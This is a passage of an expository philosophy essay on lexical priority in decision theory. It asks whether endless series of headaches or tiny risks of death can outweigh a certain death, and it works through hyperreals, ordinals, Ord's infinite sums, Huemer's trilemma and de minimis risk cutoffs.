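Hájek objected that if salvation is worth ω, it looks negligible next to ω². Chen and Rubio reply that the existence of the number ω² doesn't mean that any outcome is that good, since only the ranking of actual outcomes matters. By the same reasoning, valuing a death at −1 doesn't commit anyone to the existence of a wrong worth −ω. On this view, the choice between ε and ε² is also harmless as long as all probabilities are real, because the rankings are then identical. The reply doesn't help in the last two rows of the table, where the rankings differ.

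The philosopher Alexander Pruss has argued that infinitesimal probabilities are arbitrary too, because there is no rational reason to give an event one rather than another. *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals* (2020) replies that Pruss's rival probabilities all come from functions that aren't internal, and that requiring internal functions removes the problem. Each ticket in a fair lottery with N tickets, where N is an infinite hyperreal whole number, then has a probability of 1/N. But someone still has to choose N, and even then a headache could be worth −1/N or −1/N². The priority of deaths over headaches gives no reason to prefer either value. The choice would matter if there could be infinitely many headaches, because their total disvalue might then equal that of a death.

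## Infinitely many small violations

Suppose an act will cause one mild headache every day forever, each for a different person. Is it as bad as causing one death? Lexical priority leaves this open, because it requires only that a death be worse than any finite number of headaches. The answer depends on which kind of penalty is used, and some kinds don't provide one.

### Totals without an end

If a death has a utility of −∞, the endless series is exactly as bad as a death. The total after n days is −nh, which falls below every real number as n grows, so the whole series also has a utility of −∞.

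Ordinals give the same answer. The total penalty after n days is n, and the smallest ordinal above all these totals is ω, the penalty for one death. Two headaches a day give totals of 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose limit is also ω, so doubling the harm makes no difference. This answer depends on assigning ω to a death. If the penalty for a death is ω² instead, a death is still worse than any finite number of headaches, but it is also worse than the endless series, whose penalty is ω.

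With lists, the series is never as bad as a death. The running totals are (0, −1), (0, −2), (0, −3) and so on. If we allow −∞ as an entry, the whole series has utility (0, −∞), which is still better than a death's (−1, 0) because its first entry is higher. But the second entry now has the same problems as an infinite penalty for death, because one headache a day ties with two and independence fails.

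A theorist could replace the total with the average number of headaches per day, which distinguishes one a day from two. But *Evaluating the Infinite*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that averages miss finite differences. A series of daily headaches that starts tomorrow has the same average as one that starts today, although it contains one fewer headache.

With hyperreals, the totals are −ε, −2ε, −3ε and so on. They keep falling but never reach −1. A falling sequence of real numbers with a lower bound always converges to its greatest lower bound, but this sequence has no greatest lower bound. If b is a lower bound, then −(n + 1)ε ≥ b for every n, so −nε ≥ b + ε for every n. Therefore b + ε is also a lower bound, and it is greater than b.

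Halpern's (2018) *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* uses the sequence ε, 2ε, 3ε, … to make this point. Even ½, ¾, ⅞, … has no least upper bound once there are infinitesimals, because 1 − ε is above every term and so is the smaller number 1 − 3ε. Halpern therefore takes limits separately for the coefficients of each power of ε. Then ½, ¾, ⅞, … converges to 1. If the first headache counts as −ε and each later one counts half as much as the one before, the total is −2ε. If every headache counts as −ε, the running totals have coefficients −1, −2, −3, …, which don't converge, so the endless series still has no total.

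### Summing up to ω

Ord proposes a different way to add up infinitely many terms, by treating the sequence of running totals as a hyperreal. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls the hyperreal they represent ω (this is not the ordinal ω). In effect, the rule adds up the first ω terms. The series 2 + 2 + 2 + … totals 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … totals ω − 1, so doubling the harm or removing a single headache changes the total.

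If each headache has a utility of −ε and a death has −1, one headache a day forever totals −εω. The answer then depends on ε:

- If ε = 1/ω, the total is −1, exactly as bad as one death.
- If ε = 1/ω², the total is −1/ω, which is infinitesimal, so the series is less bad than a death.
- If ε = 1/√ω, the total is −√ω, which is worse than any finite number of deaths.

As before, the choice of ε makes no difference to finite numbers of headaches.

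| Scheme | One headache a day forever | Two headaches a day forever |
|---|---|---|
| Death at −∞ | As bad as one death | As bad as one death |
| Ordinals, death at ω | As bad as one death | As bad as one death |
| Lists, deaths first | Less bad than a death | Same as one a day |
| Hyperreals, limits of totals | No total | No total |
| Sum up to ω, ε = 1/ω | As bad as one death | As bad as two deaths |
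| Sum up to ω, ε = 1/ω² | Less bad than a death | Less bad than a death, but twice as bad as one a day |
| Sum up to ω, ε = 1/√ω | As bad as √ω deaths | As bad as 2√ω deaths |

Even with a smaller ε, an endless series of headaches can be as bad as a death. Suppose the act causes one headache on the first day, three on the second, five on the third and so on. The running totals are 1, 4, 9, …, so the sum is ω² headaches, which is as bad as a death when ε = 1/ω². The same is possible for any infinitesimal ε. A sequence of real numbers represents 1/ε, and one can always schedule finitely many headaches each day so that the running total is at least as high as that sequence every day. The series is then at least as bad as a death, a result that lists avoid.

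Applying the rule to infinitesimal penalties also goes beyond Ord's paper, which lists as a limitation that its method doesn't directly sum terms that aren't real numbers. One can count the headaches first and multiply by −ε afterwards, as above, but comparisons between different ranks of harm can then go wrong. Suppose ε = 1/ω. One death a day forever totals −ω. The series of 1, 3, 5, … headaches totals −ω² × 1/ω, which is also −ω. The two series tie, although every day the death is worse than that day's headaches. Ord gives the general form of this problem. A value of ω every day should total ω², but so does the stream 1, 3, 5, …, which has a lower value every day.

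Another difficulty is choosing where to stop the sum. The number ω/2 is also greater than every finite number, so a sum up to ω/2 includes every finite day too. With ε = 1/ω, the endless series would then be only half as bad as a death. There is no smallest infinite hyperreal, so the sum has no natural stopping point. Ord suggests that ω might serve as a unit, like the platinum rod that once defined the metre. That works for comparing infinite series with each other, but changing the unit changes how a series compares with a death, which isn't an infinite series.

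### Relabelling the victims

Swapping the headaches on finitely many days doesn't change the total, because the running totals are the same from some day onwards. Rearranging infinitely many headaches can change it. Suppose infinitely many people get a headache and infinitely many others don't, all at the same time. To use the rule, we have to number the people. If the victims have the even numbers, the total is ω/2 headaches, rounded down to a whole number. If they have the square numbers 1, 4, 9, …, the total is only √ω, again rounded down.

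If ε is 3/ω, the headaches together are about one and a half times as bad as a death under the first numbering, but their total is infinitesimal under the second. Renumbering the victims therefore reverses the comparison with a death, although nobody's headache has changed.

The same problem arises without hyperreals. Suppose everyone with an even number has a headache, and person 1 now gets one too. One more person suffers and nobody benefits, so the outcome should be worse. But infinitely many people still have headaches and infinitely many don't, so we can renumber everyone to make the new outcome look exactly like the old one. If numbering doesn't matter, the two outcomes are equally bad. We must therefore give up either the principle that an extra headache always makes things worse or the principle that numbering never matters. Ord keeps the first, citing a 1998 proof by Luc Lauwers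 that the two conflict.

When the headaches happen one after another, time provides an order, but shifting the series still has large effects. Take a series with one headache on the first day, two on the second, three on the third and so on. Postponing it by a day reduces the total by ω headaches. If ε = 1/ω, the delay is as good as preventing a death. This seems absurd, but the postponed series 0, 1, 2, … is also what we would get by preventing one headache every day, which is clearly an improvement. Ord argues that nothing in the two series allows us to treat these cases differently.

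People spread across space have no such natural order. Ord sees no way to apply the method to a mere set of infinitely many people, and applying it to space requires choosing a point from which to start counting.

### Dependence on the ultrafilter

Some totals also depend on the ultrafilter, which determines which sets of positions count as large when we compare two sequences. Suppose one series has a headache on every odd day and another has one on every even day. Their running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, … and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, …. The totals are equal after an even number of days, and the odd-day total is one higher after an odd number. If the ultrafilter counts the set of even positions as large, ω is even and the two series tie. If it counts the set of odd positions as large, ω is odd and the odd-day series is worse by one headache.

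The choice of ultrafilter can change the total by far more than one headache, and can even determine whether a series of headaches is worse than a death. Suppose there are headaches on day 1, none on days 2 and 3, headaches every day from 4 to 7, none from 8 to 15, headaches every day from 16 to 31, and so on in blocks that double in length. The share of days so far with a headache keeps moving between about one third and about two thirds forever. Depending on the ultrafilter, the sum up to ω can be anything from about ω/3 to about 2ω/3. If ε = 2/ω, the series could be about two thirds as bad as a death or about four thirds as bad.

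Ord considers three responses. The first is to leave such totals undefined. The second is to choose one ultrafilter, which gives every series a total, although nobody can fully specify the choice. The third, which Ord adopts, is to accept a comparison only if it holds for every ultrafilter. An extra headache then always makes a series worse by exactly one headache, but it is indeterminate whether the series in doubling blocks is worse than a death.

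This response makes the ranking incomplete. For streams of real numbers, it produces the same ranking as the older "overtaking" criterion, on which one stream is better than another if its running total is higher from some time onwards. Incompleteness is hard to avoid. Ord cites results by William Zame, Luc Lauwers and Ram Dubey showing that any ranking of infinite streams that counts every individual improvement and ignores finite reorderings is either incomplete or requires the axiom of choice.

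### Infinitely many expected headaches

The expected number of headaches can be infinite even if the actual number is certain to be finite. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and causes 2ⁿ headaches if this takes n tosses. It causes two headaches with probability ½, four with probability ¼, eight with probability ⅛ and so on. Each possibility adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected number, which is therefore infinite. This is a negative version of the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738.

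Since a death is worse than any finite number of headaches, every possible result of the machine is better than a death. By dominance, running it should be better than causing a death for certain. A penalty of −∞ violates dominance because the machine and the death both have an expected utility of −∞. Ordinals can't represent the machine at all, since they have no fractions. With lists, the machine's utility is (0, −∞), which correctly ranks above the death's (−1, 0), but a machine that causes twice as many headaches in every case gets the same utility as the original.

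Ord handles such gambles by adding up the contributions in order of the size of the outcome, up to ω. Up to size n, the number of possible outcomes is log₂ n, rounded down, and each contributes 1. The expected number of headaches is therefore log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but infinitely smaller than ω. With ε = 1/ω, running the machine is infinitely less bad than a death. Ord also notes that no gamble over finite numbers can have an expected value as high as kω, for any positive real number k. With this ε, no gamble over finite numbers of headaches can be as bad as any positive real probability of a death.

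The order of addition matters here as well. If we add the contributions in order of the number of tosses instead, the total is ω, and with ε = 1/ω the machine is exactly as bad as a certain death. With Ord's order, doubling every number of headaches leaves the total 2 short of double, because the largest outcome previously included in the sum up to ω is now too large to include. Ord suggests that adding over the probability scale, from 0 to 1, might solve this problem.

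The machine's value also conflicts with dominance. A series with a headache on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on forever has the same total, log₂ ω rounded down. So under the rule, the machine is exactly as bad as this endless series, although the machine is certain to cause only finitely many headaches. Ord acknowledges the conflict, and his best guess is that the relevant principle doesn't hold for infinite gambles.

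### Endless risks of a death

An endless series of acts might instead repeatedly risk a grave violation. Let the nth act have an independent chance pₙ of causing a death. The expected number of deaths is then p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, which can be finite or infinite.

Suppose pₙ = 1/(n + 1)², so the chances are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. They add up to about 0.64. The chance that nobody has died after n acts is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which falls towards ½, so there is an even chance that nobody ever dies. With lists, the first entry for the series is about −0.64, so the series is better than a certain death and worse than any number of headaches.

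If the chances are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. The chance that nobody has died after n acts is 1/(n + 1), which falls towards zero, and the chance that infinitely many people eventually die is 1.

A penalty of −∞ can't distinguish these series from each other, or either of them from a single act with a tiny risk. Lists can distinguish the finite sum from the infinite one, but have trouble comparing two infinite sums. If every act in one series carries a 50% risk of death and every act in another carries a 1% risk, both lists have a first entry of −∞, so the second entry breaks the tie. If the 1% series also causes one headache, it ranks below the 50% series, although lexical priority requires the risk of death to take precedence over headaches.

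Ord's rule does better here, and it needs no extension because the terms are real numbers. The two series total −0.5ω and −0.01ω, so the 1% series is better whether or not it causes a headache. The series with chances of ½, ⅓, ¼, … totals roughly −log ω, which is infinitely better than either. Ord also assigns an infinitesimal probability, about 1/ω, to no one dying in this last series.

Even when the total risk is finite, a ranking that holds for every finite part of a series may not hold for the whole. Suppose a single act has a ⅓ chance of causing a death, while a series causes one headache at the start and then adds risks of death of 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on. If at most one death can occur, the total risk of the series is the sum of these chances. After any finite number of steps, the sum is below ⅓, so lists rank the series up to that point above the single act. The infinite sum is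 exactly ⅓, so the first entries are equal and the headache makes the whole series worse.

Halpern gives a similar example with infinitesimal probabilities. One event has probability ⅓ − ε, and an infinite series of separate events has probabilities 1/6, 1/12, 1/24, and so on. Any finite number of events in the series are together less likely than the first event, but all of them together have probability ⅓ and are more likely. Halpern calls this a "lack of continuity in decision-making" and notes that lexicographic lists of probabilities produce it too. For the same reason, we can't conclude that an endless series of headaches is better than a death just because every finite number is.

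### Which infinite principles can be kept?

Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no new kind of number can solve the problem of gambles like the headache machine. Suppose that every headache counts the same and dominance holds. A version of the machine that causes no headaches if the first n tosses all land tails causes n headaches in expectation. The full machine is worse than this version, so it is worse than n headaches for every n. Any utility assigned to it must therefore be lower than that of every finite number of headaches. But an outcome with such a utility would be worse than every result the machine could produce, and so, by dominance, worse than the machine itself. Therefore no outcome can be exactly as bad as the machine, whether its utility is a hyperreal, a surreal or a list.

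Pedersen and Alexander do assign values to unbounded gambles, while respecting dominance. Their theorem avoids the contradiction because the payoffs themselves are real numbers, so no outcome has the same value as the machine. But this approach has another cost. Let X be the machine's number of headaches. Let Y be the number if heads and tails swap roles on the first toss only, and let Z be the number if the machine ignores the first toss and starts counting from the second. If the first toss is heads, X is 2 and Y is 2Z. If it is tails, X is 2Z and Y is 2. Either way,

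X + Y = 2 + 2Z.

X, Y and Z all have the same probabilities of causing two headaches, four and so on. If they also had the same value v, then 2v would equal 2 + 2v, which is impossible. So any additive valuation must rank some gambles differently even though they give the same chance of every outcome. Russell and Isaacs cite a more general result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane.

Dominance compares outcomes one by one. Russell and Isaacs defend a stronger principle, Countable Independence, which extends independence to infinite mixtures. Suppose X₁ is at least as good as Y₁, X₂ is at least as good as Y₂, and so on. Then any mixture of the Xs is at least as good as the mixture of the Ys with the same probabilities, and it is better if some X with positive probability is better than its counterpart.

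The headache machine violates this principle if every headache counts the same. The machine is a mixture of two headaches, four headaches, eight headaches and so on. It is also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself with the same probabilities. Since the machine is worse than each of its possible results, Countable Independence implies that it is worse than itself.

Russell and Isaacs describe a gambler who loses money by violating this principle, and a technician can cause needless headaches in the same way. The technician must run one of two such machines, A and B, which use different coins. A is at hand. Fetching B would cause 50 headaches, but B comes with medicine that would cure 100 others, so the technician sets out to fetch it. On the way, the technician learns that A would cause 16 headaches. Since B is worse than any finite number of headaches, even with the medicine, the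 technician decides to run A instead. The technician would have switched whatever the result for A had been, and so always ends up running A after causing 50 needless headaches.

Similar stories are among the main arguments for ordinary independence, and Russell and Isaacs think that anyone who accepts them in finite cases should accept them here. Violating either principle can also lead people to avoid free information or reject the advice of a better-informed friend who shares their values.

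Countable Independence is compatible with lexical priority. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies it if and only if lists of real numbers between −1 and 1 can represent the ranking. The lists may be infinitely long, but every entry must be bounded. For example, *a* deaths and *b* headaches could have the utility

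(−a/(a + 1), −b/(b + 1)).

Any number of headaches is then better than a death. An endless series of headaches can have utility (0, −1), which is worse than any finite number of headaches but still better than a death. The second entry of the machine's utility is about −0.76, so the machine is slightly worse than three certain headaches.

The theorem also rules out an endless series of wrongs in which each is infinitely worse than the one before, though it allows one in which each is infinitely less bad. If the wrongs kept getting infinitely worse, a gamble that gave each of them a positive probability would be worse than every one of its possible results, just like the machine.

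On a bounded scale, equal harms can't all count equally. The scale above ranks a 49% chance of a billion deaths as better than one certain death, because their first entries are about −0.49 and −0.5. A different bounded scale could restrict such results to larger numbers of deaths but not prevent them. Once the number of deaths is large enough, another million must matter less than a one-in-a-million chance of the first death.

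Russell and Isaacs quote Vann McGee's objection that bounded utility would require us, at some point, to give up a thousand years of happiness in the distant future for a Snickers bar today. They find similar objections about saving large numbers of people from harm especially troubling, and conclude that it is reasonable to be suspicious of Countable Independence. Someone who insists that each headache counts as much as any other headache, and each death as much as any other death, can keep ordinary independence and dominance but has to give up Countable Independence.

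## Tiny chances of a grave violation

The best-known objection to lexical priority concerns risks so small that people ordinarily ignore them. In an example from Smith, a friend feels a headache coming on, and you could drive a short way to the pharmacy for painkillers. Suppose the drive has a 1 in 100 million (0.00000001) chance of killing someone, and staying at home has none. If utilities are lists with deaths first and headaches second, the drive has an expected utility of (−0.00000001, 0), and staying at home has (0, −1). The drive ranks lower because its first entry is lower, so under lexical priority you ought to stay at home.

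Helping more people doesn't change the ranking. If the drive would bring painkillers to a million sufferers, staying at home has a utility of (0, −1,000,000), which still ranks higher than driving. Infinitesimal penalties lead to the same ranking. With a finite penalty, driving ranks higher even when it relieves only a single headache, if a death is less than 100 million times as bad as the headache.

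Nearly everything people do has some chance of killing someone, so the rule against causing deaths determines nearly every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the use of lists for moral constraints "implausibly fanatical", because it requires people to minimise the chance of a violation no matter what else they must give up.

### Huemer's three options

Huemer turns the objection into a general argument against lexical priority. Suppose one act is certain to produce a large quantity of some lesser good, such as relief from headaches, but has a probability p of breaking a higher rule. The alternative produces none of the good and carries no risk. The argument then runs as follows:

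1. On any lexical view, no quantity of the lesser good can justify the act if p is 1.
2. If p is between 0 and 1, the view must take one of three forms. Under Zero Risk Tolerance, no quantity of the good can justify any positive risk. Under Maximal Risk Tolerance, enough of the good can justify any risk short of certainty. Under the Risk Threshold View, enough of the good can justify risks below some level t, and nothing can justify risks above it.
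3. Zero Risk Tolerance is absurdly restrictive.
4. Maximal Risk Tolerance makes the higher rule pointless.
5. The Risk Threshold View can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both.
6. So we should reject lexical priority.

Huemer defends the second premise by holding fixed every morally relevant feature of the case except p. If a higher risk is never easier to justify than a lower one, then as p rises there is at most one point at which justification becomes impossible, and it must be 0, 1 or somewhere between them.

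Each option matches a way of assigning utilities. Suppose each further headache counts for less than the last, so that their total disutility approaches a limit b but never reaches it. Let a death have disutility D, which is at least b. A chance p of a death has disutility pD, and enough headaches can outweigh it if pD is less than b. If b equals D, this is true of every p below 1, which is Maximal Risk Tolerance. If b is less than D, it is true only of p below the threshold b/D. For Zero Risk Tolerance, b/D would have to be smaller than every positive real number. This is impossible if b and D are positive real numbers, so Zero Risk Tolerance needs lists or infinitesimals.

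In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) use orthodox expected utility theory to defend absolutism. In the encyclopedia's illustration, the value of saving lives never exceeds 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. Saving enough lives can then justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone, but never a certain killing. This reply keeps all four axioms, but the theorist has to accept both that each further life saved counts for less and the problems of thresholds.

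### What the two extremes cost

Huemer's simplest example of Zero Risk Tolerance is an absolute duty to keep promises. Whatever you are about to do, you might once have promised not to do it and then forgotten. If any chance of breaking a promise makes an act wrong, every act is wrong. Anscombe's ban on knowingly punishing the innocent would similarly prevent courts from punishing anyone, because no court is ever absolutely certain of a defendant's guilt.

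Huemer gives another example to test the view, suggested by Parfit, that no quantity of lesser goods can make up for the loss of the best things in life. A donor can give money to a charity that will greatly improve many lives that are barely worth living, or to an art school that might produce a masterpiece. With enough training and pay, anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece, though for most people the chance is vanishingly small. So, on this view, all charitable donations should go to art. If governments may fund art at all, perhaps their whole budgets should go to it, apart from spending on the police, roads and other services that artists need to work efficiently.

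The examples of the promise and the court assume that a risky act is wrong whatever the alternatives are. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, calls this Option Absolutism and contrasts it with Relational Absolutism, under which an act is wrong only in comparison with the other acts available. Suppose someone must force a stranger to play Russian roulette with either five or six bullets in a six-chamber revolver. An Option Absolutist would prohibit both, while a Relational Absolutist would require five bullets, because that gives the victim some chance of survival. Lists of utilities are relational. They rank five bullets, at (−5/6, 0), above six, at (−1, 0), and if there are finitely many options, at least one is permissible. Lee-Stronach argues that even Kant, Anscombe and Nozick are better understood as relational, so a small chance of breaking a promise needn't make every act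 wrong.

This answers the charge of paralysis but not the pharmacy case, because staying at home is an option and ranks higher. Lee-Stronach calls the remaining difficulty the Low Risk Problem and illustrates it with an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving vehicles. With the higher limit, there is a 0.001 chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would score −1,000 for public safety. With the current limit, the chance of carelessness is 0.45, but it would score only −2. The expected score is −1 for the higher limit and −0.9 for the current one, so the official must keep the current limit, even though the higher one would very probably be safe and passengers would prefer it.

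This example is a weaker objection to lexical priority than the drive. The higher limit scores 1 for passenger satisfaction and the current limit scores −1, so an official using a finite penalty would also keep the current limit if a point of public safety were worth more than 20 points of satisfaction. Many people who reject lexical priority would accept that rate. A finite penalty would forbid the drive only if it made a death worse than 100 million headaches.

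Maximal Risk Tolerance permits the drive, but also almost everything else. A gun can jam and a poison can be stale, so even a determined murderer isn't certain to kill. If the absolute rule applies only at a probability of exactly 1, it never applies to a real decision. Huemer concludes that the rule would then have little point. In the art school example, no donation is ever certain to create or preserve a masterpiece, so the supposedly infinite value of masterpieces would never affect what anyone should do.

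### The skier

The pharmacy case involves uncertainty about what will happen. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) raise the problem with a case where you are uncertain what kind of act you would be performing. (This is Michael Smith; the pharmacy example is Martin Smith's.) A skier heading down a slope will trigger an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. You can save them only by shooting the skier dead. According to your moral theory, you ought to kill a culpable attacker to protect others, but you must never kill someone who endangers them innocently. You can't tell whether the skier knows about the danger.

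Let p be the probability that the skier is innocent. If killing an innocent person comes first in the list and failing to save people comes second, shooting has an expected utility of (−p, 0) and not shooting has (0, −10). You may shoot only if p is exactly 0, so even if you are 99.9999% sure that the skier is a murderer, you must let ten people die. Under Maximal Risk Tolerance, you may shoot someone who is 99.9999% likely to be innocent, as long as enough lives are at stake. A finite penalty gives a more moderate answer. If killing an innocent person is 1,000 times as bad as failing to save one, you should shoot when 1,000p is less than 10, or p is below 1%.

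Huemer points out that many absolutists think it permissible to kill even an innocent threat, so they would shoot however likely it is that the threat is innocent. He therefore relies mainly on the criminal trial, where the ban on punishing the innocent is much less controversial. The two cases have the same structure, because both the judge and the person with the rifle know what will happen to the target and are unsure only whether the target deserves it.

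### Do headaches ever matter?

A related objection is that the lower ranks have almost no effect on choices. With lists, headaches matter only if the options carry exactly the same chance of a death, and two real options almost never do. Suppose the pharmacy is four kilometres away and the risk of the drive is proportional to its length. If a second pharmacy is ten metres closer, driving there instead reduces the risk by about 1 in 40 billion. Ranking by lists then requires you to choose the closer one, even if it sells only a painkiller that takes hours to work. In practice, someone who ranks by lists would behave almost exactly like someone who cares only about deaths.

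Even when the options appear to carry the same risk of death, headaches can't decide between them straight away. If further research might reveal a tiny difference in risk, it offers some chance of preventing a death, which outranks any number of headaches people suffer while they wait. You would have to keep investigating unless the research was itself dangerous or could not possibly help.

The setup of some choices does create exact ties. If Jill, the doctor in Jackson's example, had only drugs B and C to choose from, each would have a ½ chance of killing her patient. If one of ten million indistinguishable pills contains poison, every pill carries the same risk. These probabilities depend on the evidence, not on the chemistry of a particular pill, so ignorance can make them exactly equal.

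But for headaches to break such a tie, the options must differ in a way that affects headaches but not the chance of a death. If drug B also causes headaches, that might be a clue that B is the poison. A reliable tie needs a device that makes the chance of a death independent of the headaches. Suppose a fair coin determines which of two sealed bottles will contain poison, and someone independently attaches a packet of headache tablets to the left-hand bottle. If you must drink from one bottle and would keep anything attached to it, the risk is ½ either way and you should choose the left one.

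Another kind of tie occurs when all the options share one source of risk that none of them affects. For example, two days might have the same background risk, but one has no headaches and the other has ten thousand. Lotteries, randomised trials and philosophers' examples can have this structure by design. Ordinary choices about travel, food and medicine rarely do, because almost any difference that affects comfort also changes someone's chance of dying very slightly. The ties show that the lower entries have a meaning, but not that they have much practical use.

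One might try to give headaches more influence by treating nearly equal risks as equal, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose differences of less than one in a million count as ties, and compare three options:

| Option | Chance of a death, per million | Headaches |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 |

A and B count as tied on deaths, so B is better because it causes fewer headaches. For the same reason, C is better than B. But the difference in deaths between A and C is too large to ignore, so A is better than C, which violates transitivity.

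### Accepting the result

A believer in lexical priority can accept that the drive is wrong, which keeps expected utility in its list form and needs no new principle. How much this demands depends on which deaths the first entry counts. If it counts only deaths that you cause, the view requires you to travel, cook and meet people as little as possible. If it counts all deaths, you must also give up every comfort whose time or money would have any chance of saving a life if spent differently, and giving up the pharmacy drive is one of the smaller sacrifices.

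Defenders might add that intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable. Lee-Stronach cites psychological research showing that people tend to overweight small probabilities. But this bias would make the drive seem more objectionable than it is, so correcting for it strengthens the case for driving. Many people also accept such risks for themselves. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone cycles to the shop instead of walking, which saves half an hour but slightly raises the risk of a fatal accident. If the painkillers themselves had a 1 in 100 million chance of killing your friend, who wanted them anyway, lists would rank handing them over below withholding them.

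The ranking can also depend on risks that nobody can estimate. If you stay at home, your friend might trip because of the headache or drive to the pharmacy instead of you. If the risk from staying is 1.1 in 100 million, you ought to drive, but if it is 0.9 in 100 million, you ought to stay. This difference settles the question when we use lists, although with a moderate finite penalty it would be worth far less than a headache. So someone who accepts the result often won't know what it requires.

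### Restricting the rule to intentional acts

Some absolutists distinguish between intended harm and harm that is merely foreseen. On an absolutist version of the doctrine of double effect, it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but it can be permissible to harm them as a side effect of pursuing something good. A pilot may therefore bomb a military target knowing that some civilians will die, but may not bomb civilians to frighten their government. You don't intend to kill anyone by driving to the pharmacy, so if you can be certain of your own intentions, Zero Risk Tolerance no longer rules out the drive.

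Huemer's first objection, taken from Jackson and Michael Smith, is that people can't be completely certain of their own intentions, because unconscious intentions might exist and the driver might have one. Huemer thinks absolutists can avoid this objection by prohibiting only conscious intentions to harm the innocent.

The more serious objection is that one can intentionally harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent. Anyone who shoots the skier does so on purpose, however likely the skier is to be innocent. An absolutist could reply that an act is wrong only if it is intentional under the description "harming someone innocent". But this would excuse the pilot who bombs civilians. The pilot can truthfully say that the victims' innocence was irrelevant, because the plan would have worked just as well, and the reason for the bombing would have been the same, if everyone in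 the city had been a combatant.

The pilot is the standard example of someone who violates the doctrine, so the doctrine's defenders can't accept this excuse. They would presumably say that it is wrong to harm people intentionally when one has good reason to believe that they are innocent. Huemer then asks how probable their innocence must be, and the defenders face the same three options again.

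The restriction therefore handles the drive but not the skier or the trial. It also gives up part of the original conviction. Suppose fumes from a painkiller factory are certain to kill one neighbour a year. The owners don't intend these deaths, so the restricted rule allows the relief of enough headaches to outweigh them. The restriction is compatible with expected utility in list form, since the first entry can be minus the probability that an act intentionally kills an innocent person.

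Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, also applies moral rules to intentional acts but rejects the expected utility form. In one example, a farmer wants to drive a truck of wheat across fields where children often play, and the truck is too high for the driver to see them. Driving across is wrong, and it can't become permissible in July, when the school holidays make an accident more likely. But if it is September, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away during the harvest, and the truck is carrying food to people in a famine, the farmer ought to drive across.

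Tenenbaum accepts that probabilities matter in these cases, since a change that only makes a good result more likely can't turn a permissible act into a wrong one. But this doesn't imply that we should multiply the badness of a death by its probability. Multiplying makes sense if the aim is to produce as much of some value as possible, and many deontologists think morality has no such aim. On Tenenbaum's view, risk changes what act a person is performing. Driving with a remote chance of an accident is a different act from killing, so the rule against killing doesn't apply to it, though other rules may.

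This avoids the trilemma by denying that cases with different values of p involve the same act. But the theorist then needs separate principles for risky acts, with no formula to connect them. Lee-Stronach objects in general terms that people who judge risks case by case can't be sure their principles are consistent, whereas maximising expected value is provably consistent.

### Certainty, dominance and knowledge

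In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney proposes a test that uses probabilities without averaging utilities. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose you have tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Tarsney assigns ∞ to keeping a promise, −∞ to breaking one, 20 to attending the game when you made no promise, and 5 to helping when you made none. If p is the probability that you promised, helping has a chance p of reaching at least 20, and going to the game has a chance 1 − p. So helping dominates exactly when p is at least ½.

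This rule would permit the pharmacy drive, but it is far too lenient for deaths, since it doesn't forbid a 49% chance of killing someone to relieve a headache. Even the limit of ½ depends on treating a kept duty as infinitely good. If staying at home isn't infinitely good, it is worse than a drive on which nobody dies, because your friend still has a headache. Staying at home then can't dominate the drive unless the drive is certain to kill, which brings back the problem with Maximal Risk Tolerance.

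Others make duties depend on what the agent knows. Anscombe's rule is against *knowingly* punishing an innocent person, and people know many things that aren't certain. Someone who fires at a victim from a metre away knows that the shot will kill, even though the gun might jam. A ban on knowingly killing therefore applies to real murders and permits the drive. Huemer replies that a country with criminal courts knows that it will punish some innocent people, so setting them up would also seem to violate the rule. A defender can answer that the rule forbids punishing a particular defendant whom one knows to be innocent, but not running courts that one knows will punish some innocent person or other.

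Yoaav Isaacs has proposed a stricter condition, on which a morally risky act is permissible only if the agent knows that it doesn't break the rule. Lee-Stronach notes that Isaacs doesn't ultimately endorse this condition. You don't know whether the skier is innocent, so a ban on knowingly killing the innocent allows you to shoot, while Isaacs's condition forbids it.

Both conditions permit the drive if you know that you won't kill anyone on the way, and most drivers would say they know this. Either condition can be combined with lists of utilities by calculating each probability on the assumption that everything the agent knows is true. The chance of a death on the drive is then 0, and driving, at (0, 0), ranks above staying at home, at (0, −1). The expected utility formula is unchanged, but it no longer covers every outcome that has some chance of happening. Whether this differs from setting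 a threshold depends on what knowledge is. Most people would say that they don't know their lottery ticket will lose, however unlikely it is to win, which suggests that a high probability isn't enough for knowledge. But knowledge may still require a high probability, and Tarsney observes that Isaacs's condition then closely resembles the threshold view.

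## Ignoring risks below a cutoff

One way to permit the pharmacy drive, with its 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone, is to let people ignore risks that small. Lee-Stronach and Smith both do this by adding a risk cutoff to lists of utilities. Outcomes with a risk below the cutoff play no part in the decision, and the literature calls these risks *de minimis*.

### Dropping outcomes and rescaling the rest

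For each act, one drops every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. One then works out each act's expected list and compares the lists as before.

A cutoff of 2 in 100 million excludes the fatal crash and raises the chance of a safe drive from 0.99999999 to 1. Driving now has an expected utility of (0, 0) and ranks above staying at home, which has (0, −1). A certain death is still worse than any number of headaches.

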